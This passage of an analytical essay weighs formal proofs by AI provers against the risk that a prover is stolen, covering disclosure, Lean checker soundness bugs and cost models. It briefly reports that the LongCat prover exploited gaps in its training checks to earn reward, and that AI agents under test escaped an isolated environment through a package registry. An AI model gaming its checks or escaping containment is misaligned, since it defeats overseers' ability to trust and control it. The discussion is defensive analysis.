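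If a developer publishes only the checker's verdict and withholds the proof, rivals learn at most that the statement is provable. That still helps them a little, because they can train on the statement without wasting attempts on something false. But readers have to trust the developer, which gives up the main advantage of a checked proof. An independent auditor could run the checker under a confidentiality agreement, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

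Zero-knowledge certificates are meant to avoid this choice. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, which produces such certificates for Lean theorems. It turns the checker's work into a large system of equations in which the unknowns encode the proof. The certificate shows that its maker knows a solution without revealing it.

Many certificates of this general kind rely on a fact about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. The method packs all the equations into polynomials that match everywhere if the solution is right, and compares them at a random point. Suppose the degree is at most $2^{30}$, about a billion, and there are $2^{250}$ possible points. Then a wrong solution passes with a probability of at most

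$$\frac{2^{30}}{2^{250}} = 2^{-220}.$$

The reader needs to check only a few values, however long the proof is. Random masking keeps those values from revealing anything about the solution.

Making a certificate takes much longer than checking a proof. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, zkPi could certify 57.9 percent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 percent of those in Mathlib. The con-leche kernel checks all of Mathlib in under two minutes. Faster methods may narrow the gap, but a proof with millions of lines would be far harder to certify than the single library theorems on which the researchers tested zkPi.

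Unlike an ordinary Lean proof, the certificate also depends on a cryptographic hardness assumption, and anyone who broke that assumption could forge a certificate for a false theorem. Many of the shortest certificates use elliptic curves, a type of cryptography that Cloudflare's chief executive now advises organisations to replace. Certificates based on hash functions avoid elliptic curves, and Chowdhary (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say AI-discovered cryptography flaws pose no immediate threat* that LayerZero has added a hash-based option to its Jolt Pro proving software.

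Publishing the full proof is usually best for widely used software, because many people need to recheck and maintain the proof. A certificate makes more sense when the program is secret. A manufacturer could then prove, without showing competitors the code, that its controller never opens both valves at once.

### A flaw that nobody can patch quickly

When a prover finds a flaw instead of a proof, the model's developer has to decide whom to tell. If the programmers can repair the flaw within days, delaying publication until then does little harm. The decision is harder if the flaw is in a device that nobody updates, or in an algorithm that much of the internet uses.

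Publishing immediately is easiest to defend when the system isn't in use yet, as with HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers in public, because the world is still choosing new algorithms and the ones that survive will deserve more confidence. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems at once. If a system is already in use, publishing immediately reveals the flaw to every attacker on the same day, but it also tells users who can switch the system off that they should.

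A developer that delays publishing the details of a flaw can still prove later that it knew about it. For many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to reveal them after a fix. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and in practice nobody can produce a second text with the same one. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the published one. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real. If the text is short enough to guess, outsiders could test their guesses against the hash, so the developer should add random characters to the text before hashing it.

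While publication is delayed, someone else may find the flaw. If the chance of that is 5 percent a month, the risk is 14 percent over a three-month delay and 71 percent over two years. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in current cryptography, which suggests that the chance of someone rediscovering a strong model's findings isn't negligible. But the delay has to last until users have installed the fix, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

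Telling only the affected parties lets those who can act do so sooner. This works best when there are few parties, because any of them could leak the details. If each organisation has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with 5 organisations and 39 percent with 50. Anyone left off the list stays exposed without knowing it, which was Gottheimer's objection to Glasswing.

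December's cryptographic weaknesses affected nearly everyone who uses the internet. The companies told the US government first and then supported a public warning without technical details. Partial disclosure had its own drawback. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

The company can let outsiders judge how severe a weakness is without publishing the attack. If the attack is fast enough to run, a sceptic can generate a fresh key and challenge the company to recover the secret part. If it is too slow, the company could state the attack's running time as a Lean theorem and publish a zero-knowledge certificate that it has a proof. This requires the company to prove the running time, and many attacks rest on unproved estimates. Either approach would also reveal which algorithm is weak, so rivals would know where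 to search.

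## What existing proofs still guarantee when an attacker has the prover

Security, access checks and careful disclosure can all fail, so a defender has to plan for an attacker who has the same prover. Existing proofs remain valid, and a sound checker still rejects forged ones. For example, if a proof shows that the model of a controller never opens both valves at once, a thief can't use the stolen prover to find a way to open both in that model, because none exists.

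Evidence from testing, unlike a proof, loses value when an attacker has the prover. A program that has run for ten years without a break-in has withstood the attackers of that period, but an attacker with a stolen prover may be more capable than any of them. Kang and Kim use the term "lucky guesser" for a system that has passed all its tests but has no proof.

Even a checked proof makes the deployed system safe only under four conditions, which Kang and Kim set out:

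- The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only real proofs.
- The theory, meaning the logic and its axioms, is consistent.
- The definitions say what people meant by "safe".
- The model matches the system that people actually run.

The proof establishes none of these four. An attacker who can't find a counterexample to the theorem has to look for a failure in one of them, and a strong prover helps with that search.

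### Holes in the checker

A thief attacking a checker would try to get it to accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Any other statement follows from False, including "this program is safe".

In the summer of 2026, testers using AI found several ways to do this in Lean. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for the July 22 release, reports that Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It required a hostile metaprogram, which is code inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. Such code already had cruder ways to cheat, because it runs in the same process as the kernel. The recommended defence is Comparator, a tool that the bug did not affect. It processes a stranger's file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks that data against a statement the user trusts.

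Three days later Ramana Kumar published a worse example, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug behind it worked even through Comparator.

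Lean's chief architect explains the trick in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Users can define new kinds of data with parameters. In certain nested definitions, if the data never used a parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter without checking it, so a malformed expression there could go undetected. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, did examine that expression. But an older version had an unrelated bug that made it accept one kind of malformed expression, and Kumar's proof contained that kind. The nanoda bug had been public for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

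The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. The fixes first appeared in August, in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

| Fault | How a forger could use it | Did nanoda accept the forgery? |
|---|---|---|
| Unused parameters escaped checking (the Collatz case) | Hide a malformed expression in one | An old version did, because of its own bug |
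| Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier questions | Ask the questions in a helpful order | No |
| The kernel answered "not a proposition" when it should have rejected a malformed term | Extract data that the logic treats as hidden | Yes |
| A 32-bit counter of references to an object overflowed | Make the kernel free memory still in use, on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free | No, it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

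The checker failed in all these cases, but none of the accounts includes an established theorem that turned out to be false. The false theorems came from deliberately constructed inputs. According to the 4.34.0 notes, the three later bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for projects that process only their own code.

A flaw in the kernel mainly threatens proofs that arrive after someone has learned to exploit it. A proof that uses only valid steps stays valid when the flaw is discovered, but its owner may have to check it again to tell it from a forgery. AI-written proofs should be treated with the same caution as a stranger's, even if nobody meant any harm. The LongCat prover, for example, learned to exploit gaps in its training checks because doing so earned rewards.

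### What a second checker adds

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first.

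Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some counterexamples. Selsam had found another batch of mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Nanoda also rejects both exploits that an OpenAI agent later built from the equality fault. These were tests, though, and nobody had sent the forgeries to a victim. The malformed-term bug supports Paulson, because nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as Lean's kernel.

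A second checker helps because a thief then needs a single invalid proof that both checkers accept. It helps less against a thief who is better at finding holes, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance per year of finding a usable hole in the official kernel, and the same chance for the second checker. If the holes are unrelated, the chance of finding both is 0.25 percent. But programmers copy designs and make similar mistakes. If a fifth of the holes found in the official kernel also exist in the second checker, the chance of getting an invalid proof past both is about 1.2 percent. If the stolen prover is good enough to raise the chance for each checker from 5 to 50 percent, the chance of getting past both rises to 30 percent, so the second checker removes less than half of the risk.

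A proof about the checker holds however good the attackers are, so con-leche, the kernel with a consistency proof, is more valuable than just another kernel. De Moura expects a third verified kernel, lean4lean, within a few months. It follows the official kernel closely and also contained the Collatz bug, in a part that its unfinished proof did not yet cover. Finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. Lean's strictest recheck also includes a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, whereas the ordinary version might return a wrong answer.

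Experts disagree about whether people would notice a forgery that passed the checkers. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Max argues that models trained to get proofs accepted will learn to cheat, and that people can easily misread code. Thomas also expects forgeries but thinks they are brittle. For example, if someone prints the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code and feeds it back to Lean, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

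Thomas worries more about a small exploit buried in 100 million lines. I think misuse adds another problem with relying on expert scrutiny. The bet concerns a proof that attracts attention because it claims to settle something important, but a thief would do better to send a dull proof about a software update to a company that accepts updates automatically.

### A contradiction in the theory

A flawless checker would still accept proofs of false statements if the rules it enforces contradict each other. For safety claims, Kang and Kim show that consistency is all the theory needs. Suppose a theory $T$ proves that the repaired parser never violates its specification, yet some message $x_0$ makes it do so after $s_0$ steps. Running a program for a fixed number of steps is a finite calculation, and $T$ can reproduce any such calculation as a proof. So we would have

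$$T \vdash \forall x\, \forall s\; \neg \mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s) \quad \text{and} \quad T \vdash \mathrm{Viol}(P, x_0, s_0),$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". The theory would contradict itself. If the other three conditions hold, then, anyone who breaks a verified program has also shown that the theory behind its proof is inconsistent.

A thief could ask the prover to look for a contradiction in the theory the proofs rely on. Defenders can't completely rule one out, because no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). They can prove the theory consistent in a stronger one, but then they have to trust the stronger one. Even so, instead of relying on a new unproved claim for every program, they rely on one claim for all their proofs, that the theory is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century.

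None of the Lean failures belongs here. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Thomas complains that the theory still lacks a full mathematical description and is partly whatever the kernel accepts, which blurs the distinction a little in practice. A contradiction in the theory would be a disaster for mathematics, but I suspect engineers could save most safety proofs by redoing them in a weaker theory, since reasoning about a parser needs little beyond arithmetic and finite lists. This looks like the least promising of the four conditions for a thief to attack.

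### Definitions that say something else

Extra checkers don't help if the statement is wrong. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) shows this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis wrote a misleading version of the conjecture that used this subtraction in place of an exact equality. The primes 3 and 3 then counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, and the proof passed all six kernel checks. In a separate check of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one.

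An engineer could easily make the same mistake with the parser by specifying that the free space in the buffer, $64 - n$, is never negative. In natural numbers this is true even when $n$ is 200, so a parser with no length check would satisfy the specification.

A thief can use the prover to search for harmful behaviour that a published specification allows, then check whether the real program behaves that way. The defender can run the same search before publishing. Simple tests also help. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach fails visibly at 20, and the AlphaProof Code team put old bugs back into Signal's code to see whether the specification would expose them. Max and Thomas recommend treating new definitions as suspiciously as mathematicians treat new axioms. This caution matters most for projects that accept contributions from strangers, because a thief could submit a valid proof along with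 a slightly weakened definition.

People often skip this work when there is too much to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before readers can rely on it, and that in many cases nobody has done these tests systematically. Its example is OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code.

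Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) go further in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, arguing that translating mathematical prose into Lean faithfully is harder in general than deciding whether a program will ever halt. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to its written proof. This is a serious objection to trusting a paper's proof on the grounds that Lean accepted a similar one. It matters less for software, because a plant operator needs a correct statement and any valid proof of it, even one that doesn't follow a written argument.

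### The system underneath the proof

The compression library lean-zip shows how a proof can hold while the program built on it fails. Ten AI agents wrote and verified it as a version of the widely used library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger told a Claude agent to look for faults, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times.

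It found no memory errors in the verified code but did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$. A number with 64 bits wraps around to zero at $2^{64}$, so for the largest possible $n$ it computed

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

It reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size field triggered the overflow. The agent also found that the archive reader, which no theorem covered, accepted such size fields without checking them and ran out of memory.

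The overflow happened because the system didn't match the model used in the proofs, which assumed a correct runtime. The archive reader crashed because nobody had specified or proved anything about it. Neither bug made a theorem false. The compression theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and malicious files usually come from elsewhere. The blogger's agent, unaware of the proofs, credited Lean's type system with ruling out whole classes of memory bugs.

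Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a related mismatch, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The compiled version of one of Lean's functions for cutting up text did not match the function's logical definition. This mismatch made Lean 4.33.1 display checkmarks beside a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the theorem is true, but the same trick might have worked for a false statement.

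Kang and Kim give an example from network security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment through a package registry, a server that supplies software. Tests of the environment had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but it could also be made to send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

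No theorem can show that a formal model misdescribes the real system, so someone has to compare the two. A thief can use the prover to search the runtime, compiler or processor for behaviour that the model leaves out. Defenders can extend the proof to the compiled program, as AlphaProof Code and OSS-Verify do. They can also attack their own verified software, as the blogger did in less than a day. A sound checker and good definitions can serve many proofs, but engineers have to compare the model with reality again for every system they deploy.

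### A verified file parser after the theft

Suppose an insurance company receives claim forms as files, and someone steals the prover that wrote the proof for the company's file parser. The proof covers the compiled code on the company's ARM servers. It shows that for every file of up to 64 megabytes, the parser finishes normally and never touches memory outside its buffers. An unverified program unpacks the files before they reach the parser.

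| What the thief might try | Does the proof exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A file within the limit that makes the parser overwrite other memory | Yes, for all such files |
| A file within the limit that makes the parser run forever | Yes |
| A larger file | No, so the company must reject it before the parser starts |
| A packed file that takes over the unpacking program | No |
| A well-formed claim for an accident that never happened | No, the specification covers only memory and finishing |
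| The same attack on a laptop with a different processor | No, the compiler produced other instructions |
| Replacing the parser on the server | No, the proof is about the original |
| Decrypting claims on their way to the company | No, that depends on a hardness assumption |

The proof still rules out the two attacks only if the four conditions hold. I would worry first about the unpacking program. If it shares memory with the parser, an attacker who controls it can change the parser's data from outside, which the proof assumes nobody does. Running the two as separate processes would help, as would verifying the unpacking program.

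The company has to recheck the proof after a kernel fix, but not after the theft alone. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) uses the Collatz bug to prove that 0 = 1 and advises organisations with security-critical proofs to run them again on the patched kernel. Any safety certificate based on Lean proofs would be in doubt until then, according to the advisory. I would start with outside and AI-written proofs, especially those for updates the company accepted between the theft and the fix, and include every library they depend on. The official kernel and the second checker both need to be up to date, since the fake Collatz proof passed nanoda only because the copy used was a week old.

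Rechecking is usually quick. If con-leche keeps up the speed it reaches on Mathlib, it would check a proof of 6.5 million lines in about four minutes. If the proof passes, the company can leave the parser as it is. If the proof fails, the parser may still be safe, but the company should treat it as tested but unproven until someone finds a new proof. A company that kept only the old checker's verdict has nothing to recheck. One that holds a zero-knowledge certificate may need a new certificate too, because the old one encodes the faulty checker.

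### Published specifications as a map for attackers

Anyone who reads the parser's specification can see that the proof covers only inputs up to 64 megabytes and doesn't cover the unpacking program. Kang and Kim urge defenders to know where the remaining risk lies, because they expect the next failure there. Critics can fairly say that publishing the specification gives a thief the same knowledge.

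But a published specification helps a thief with a strong prover less than it helps other attackers. The prover can find weak parts by examining the program, so keeping the specification secret may delay the thief by only a few days. Reviewers gain more from publication, because they can't work out from the program what its owners meant to prove. Outsiders can notice a wrong definition, like the one in the Goldbach example, only if it is public. For ordinary software, I therefore think the theft of a prover strengthens the case for publishing the specification.

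Publishing a specification doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, as OpenAI's 722 papers show. Publication also helps less if the thief and the developer have the only strong provers, since outside reviewers then have to search with weaker tools. The developer can partly make up for this by running its own prover against the specification before release.

There can be reason to keep the details of a known flaw private until it is repaired. Brossard notes that Lean had no security policy and had not turned on private vulnerability reporting, so the Collatz bug went into a public list. This did little harm because de Moura's team pushed a fix within an hour of the report, but a slower repair would have been a reason to keep the details private at first.

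## Whether the guarantees are worth the risk of theft and misuse

The theft of a prover does little harm to a company whose file parser has a checked proof. But most companies have no such proofs, and a thief can search their software for vulnerabilities with one of the best tools available. A developer deciding whether to build a strong prover therefore has to compare the attacks its proofs would prevent with those a stolen copy would enable.

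The case for building one has four premises:

- Proofs can cover much of what attackers would target.
- Defenders can use them before attackers have an equally good model.
- A theft adds little, because others will soon build the same thing.
- Good custody keeps the chance of theft low.

Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, if theft is very unlikely, even proofs that prevent few attacks may be worth having.

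### How much of the damage proofs can prevent

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that hostile AI makes proofs necessary, because it will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities of any system for which no proof of safety exists. An unproved program may still be safe, but its owner doesn't know, and an attacker with a strong prover may find out first. Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They also point out that some valuable specifications are easy to write, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

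An intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so even a perfectly verified login system lets them in. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, call humans the weakest link in security. They found that AI was already having a large effect on attacks that deceive people, while most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations. One study they cite found that deceptive attacks rose by 135 percent after ChatGPT came into wide use in 2023. In Hong Kong, fraudsters stole $25 million by impersonating a chief financial officer on a video call, and a proof that the video software had no bugs would not have stopped them.

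Attacks on software have become more serious since then, and proofs help most against memory errors. Most of the bugs in Carlini and colleagues' account of Claude Mythos Preview are memory errors. But the team looked for these partly because it knew them well and could confirm them easily, so the list doesn't show what share of real attacks depends on memory errors.

Programmers can also avoid most memory errors with less effort by using a memory-safe language such as Rust, which checks for them automatically. But code that deals directly with hardware has to bypass the language's protection in places. Mythos Preview found a memory error in one such place, in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. These monitors keep cloud customers apart when they share a computer. The model could not turn the error into a working exploit. Still, a proof would be especially useful there,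 because the language gives no protection and a single flaw could expose many customers.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, proposes concentrating proofs on the parts of a system that isolate memory, control access and handle cryptography. A few verified components can protect the much larger programs around them, so proofs may prevent a larger share of losses than the share of code they cover. But attackers can switch targets. If half of all break-ins use memory errors and proofs rule out those errors, losses fall by half only if the attackers who relied on them give up. If half of those attackers succeed another way, losses fall by only a quarter.

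Other researchers doubt that proofs can cover the things that matter most. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered guarding against malicious output from a powerful AI by accepting only machine-checkable proofs. They thought this was unlikely to work because people know how to verify "almost none of the outputs that we might want". They had in mind tasks such as AI safety research, which nobody can fully specify. The objection is much weaker for a file parser, because its correct behaviour is easier to specify.

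*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of FAR.AI, makes a similar distinction. The speaker broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, and says the biological modelling that some proposals need is far beyond the state of the art. These critics mostly accept proofs about software but doubt guarantees about the physical world, where a proof covers only a model. A proof that a Mars lander's software has no bugs doesn't show that the parachute will open. Similarly, a laboratory that buys a DNA synthesiser with a safety proof still has to check whether the machine it received matches the one modelled in the proof.

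In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal proofs were often hard to produce even for relatively simple programs, but they expected advances in automated theorem proving to help. Claude Fable 5's results on verification conditions show that they were right. For ordinary software, the first premise now depends more on how many attacks go through software than on whether anyone can find the proofs.

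### Whether defenders can move first

Proving a program correct doesn't change the program. If the program has no flaw, the proof gives its owner useful assurance that it is safe, but prevents no attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If it has a flaw, the proof fails, and losses fall only after someone repairs the program and its users install the repair. A prover's benefits therefore depend on patching, which is often slow.

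When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. One reason was that Anthropic had professional reviewers check the most serious reports before sending them out, to avoid overwhelming software maintainers. The figure also covers only about a month of searching. It shows how much faster the model could find flaws than people could fix them, but not how many flaws would never be fixed.

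A well-staffed organisation can work through a backlog of bugs quickly. Galois reports that Mozilla used Mythos and other AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming, because attackers can use the same models and need only one exploitable bug, whereas defenders have to find them all. It concludes that patching can't keep up and that critical software needs proofs.

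That conclusion is too strong if both sides have the same model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a full search has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. After the defender searches once and fixes the flaws found, about 10 remain. If searches are independent, an attacker's search would find about 9 of those, but three rounds of searching and fixing by the defender would leave an average of only 0.1 flaws. If the model instead misses the same 10 flaws every time, an attacker with a stolen copy will miss them too.

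Patching works less well against an attacker who has a better model or can afford a longer search, and when programmers keep adding new flaws. A proof has the advantage in all these cases, because it leaves no flaw of the kind it covers, however good the attacker is. (Galois develops formal methods, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.)

Repairs take longest to reach the systems whose failure would do the most harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) warn that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades, and think that AI often favours the attacker. Guo and colleagues also expected attackers to benefit more in the short term. They found no demonstrated effect of AI on developing or installing repairs, the last steps of defence. Mozilla's month of fixes suggests that this finding is out of date for developing repairs, but installing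 them is a separate problem, especially in a water plant that can't shut down for an update.

Cryptography changes even more slowly, because both ends of a conversation have to support the new method. Researchers published an attack on SHA-1, a widely used hash function, in 2005, and others produced the first practical collision, two files with the same hash, in 2017. NIST has told users to phase SHA-1 out by the end of 2030, which would be 25 years after the first warning. Replacing today's public-key methods has already taken ten years. NIST asked for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, but many organisations have yet to switch.

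An AI prover can speed up the writing and verifying of new code in such a migration, but it can't replace old chips in electricity meters or persuade a supplier to upgrade. Few organisations have the money and staff to switch as quickly as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to.

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology and financial organisations called for faster action on cyber defence in an open letter. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that they asked organisations to fix existing weaknesses in their software, and leading AI companies to give defenders of critical infrastructure access, money and training. The signatories described a "defenders' window" in which decisive action could make the digital world much more secure. But they also expected AI attacks to become more numerous and complicated within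 months, and many repairs take longer than that.

Carlini and colleagues expect models that find software flaws to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now an essential part of defence. A software company can also run a model on new code before releasing it, so that attackers never see many of the bugs. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

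A fuzzer finds a crash but doesn't write the exploit, which weakens the comparison with fuzzers. In a test with about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while the two earlier models took control of none. An attacker with such a model needs less skill and time than one with a fuzzer, so defenders have less time to respond.

### What a thief gains over waiting

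The theft of a prover matters only until the thief could have got an equally good one without stealing it. Open provers were recently about seven months behind a leading closed one on mathematics problems, so that period may be short.

How reassuring a seven-month wait is depends on the period considered. If a thief steals a prover seven months before they would otherwise have had one, the theft accounts for 58 percent of their access over the first year but only 12 percent over the first five. Two people can therefore accept the same facts and disagree about how much the theft matters, if one is worried about the next year and the other is thinking about the next five. A disproportionate amount of the harm may also occur in the first year, because most of the old flaws are still open then.

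The developer's own work can shorten the time a thief would otherwise have to wait for a prover. Hubinger and colleagues argue that once people know a capability is achievable, another group is much more likely to produce a model that has it. They therefore recommend some secrecy about what powerful models can do, as well as security for the models themselves. If a developer announces a breakthrough, sees rivals copy it within a year and concludes that theft would have added little, it is ignoring its own influence on how soon they caught up. To judge whether building the prover was worthwhile, it would have to ask when the thief would have got one if the developer had never started.

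The damage from a theft also depends on who the thief is. A leading state is the most likely to get past strong security, but also the most likely to have a good laboratory of its own. A criminal group can't train such a model, so it would gain much more from stealing one, but it is less able to do so. Theft is therefore less damaging than it would be if the most capable thieves also had the most to gain. This no longer holds if a state passes the model on or someone posts the weights online.

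### Keeping the chance of theft low

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for keeping the weights of highly capable models away from rogue actors, because they fear that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for them to cause a catastrophe. A single group with unusual aims might do enormous damage even if everyone else used the model well, so their argument doesn't depend on whether defenders win on average.

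Developers can't assume a low chance of theft when they decide to build, because they have yet to achieve one. RAND has doubts about security against the most capable states, and Anthropic and Google have made only limited promises.

Developers of provers have an advantage over developers of most other AI systems. People can use a proof without access to the prover, whereas a chatbot is useful only to people who can send it questions. A prover's developer could therefore verify widely used software on an isolated network and publish only the repairs and proofs.

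This arrangement suits open-source software best. A bank may not want to send its private code to an AI company, and a hospital may need help installing a fix more than it needs a proof. Reaching such users means giving more people access to the model or placing copies in more buildings, which speeds up defence but also gives thieves more opportunities.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model combines the four premises. Let $A$ be the yearly losses from attacks, and let $c$ be the share of them that proofs remove. Let $p$ be the chance that someone steals the prover, and $q$ the chance that the thief would have had the same ability anyway. If the theft does give the thief a new ability, suppose it adds losses of $m$ times $A$, reduced in proportion to what the proofs protect. Then

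$$\text{benefit} = cA, \qquad \text{cost} = p(1-q)\,m\,(1-c)\,A.$$

With $k = p(1-q)m$, the benefit equals the cost when $c = k(1-c)$, which gives

$$c = \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If proofs remove a larger share than this, the prover is worth building.

Suppose the chance of theft is $p = 0.3$ and, if nothing were protected, a thief with a new ability would add $m = 4$ times the present losses. If the thief has an even chance of getting the ability without the theft, then $q = 0.5$ and $k = 0.6$, so proofs must remove 37.5 percent of losses. If $q = 0.9$, then $k = 0.12$, and proofs need to remove only about 11 percent.

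These inputs are invented, and nobody has good measurements of any of them, so the model is mainly useful for showing how much each one matters. With $q$ at 0.5, cutting the chance of theft from 0.3 to 0.1 through better security lowers the break-even share from 37.5 to about 17 percent. Someone who sets $q$ at 0.9 but thinks a thief would add 20 times the present losses gets 37.5 percent again.

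$c$ is a share of all losses from attacks, including fraud. If 40 percent of losses involve software flaws and proofs prevent half of those, $c$ is 20 percent. That would be enough with $q$ at 0.9 but not with $q$ at 0.5.

### Who else will have a prover

The simple model leaves out part of the benefit. If attackers will get strong provers whatever the developer does, proofs will also reduce the losses those attackers cause. Without the developer's prover, expected losses are then $A(1 + qm)$. With it, attackers have the ability if they would have had it anyway or if they steal it, so the expected losses are

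$$(1-c)\,A\,(1 + qm + k).$$

The two are equal at

$$c = \frac{k}{1 + k + qm}.$$

With the earlier inputs, the break-even share falls to about 17 percent if $q$ is 0.5 and 2.5 percent if $q$ is 0.9. These figures illustrate Tegmark and Omohundro's reasoning that building provers for defence is easier to justify the more certain it is that attackers will have powerful AI.

But defenders might also get provers elsewhere. If other companies will soon build equally good ones, they will probably sell them to banks and software companies. Suppose defenders would get an equally good prover in exactly the cases in which attackers would. The developer's decision then makes a difference only in the remaining cases, which have a probability of $1-q$. That factor multiplies both the benefit and the cost, so it cancels out:

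$$c = \frac{pm}{1+pm} = \frac{1.2}{2.2} \approx 55\%.$$

| Assumption | Break-even share if $q = 0.5$ | If $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 37.5% | 11% |
| Proofs also protect against attackers who get a prover without theft | 17% | 2.5% |
| Defenders would get a prover elsewhere whenever attackers would | 55% | 55% |

A developer who argues that others will build the same prover anyway therefore has to say who would get to use theirs. The argument is strong if the other provers would mostly serve attackers, for example because a hostile state keeps the best one to itself. If the rival is an ordinary company with its own customers, defenders would lose less by waiting for its prover, and the argument gives the developer little reason to take the risk.

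The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. Defenders can buy a prover from another company, but they also need time to repair their software, so a later start hurts them more than it hurts an attacker, who can begin searching for flaws on the first day.

### Losses during the first years

The model also treats every year alike, although proofs and repairs spread gradually and a thief can use a stolen prover at once. The figures in the following invented example come from the simple model, with $k$ again 0.6 and any theft happening at the start.

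| Year | Share of losses removed | Benefit | Expected cost of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $0.10A$ | $0.54A$ |
| 2 | 25% | $0.25A$ | $0.45A$ |
| 3 | 40% | $0.40A$ | $0.36A$ |
| 4 | 60% | $0.60A$ | $0.24A$ |
| Total | | $1.35A$ | $1.59A$ |

Over the four years, the expected cost exceeds the benefit by $0.24A$, even though proofs remove well over the break-even share by the fourth year. If the share stays at 60 percent, the fifth year's net benefit covers this shortfall. Carlini and colleagues can therefore be right about the long run even if costs exceed benefits in the first years.

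If the developer could guarantee no theft for the first two years, the expected loss would fall to $0.60A$ and defenders would have a net gain of $0.75A$. Security that eventually fails may therefore still be worth a lot, but defenders gain much less from the delay if nobody repairs the flaws reported in that time.

### Catastrophes and losses outside software

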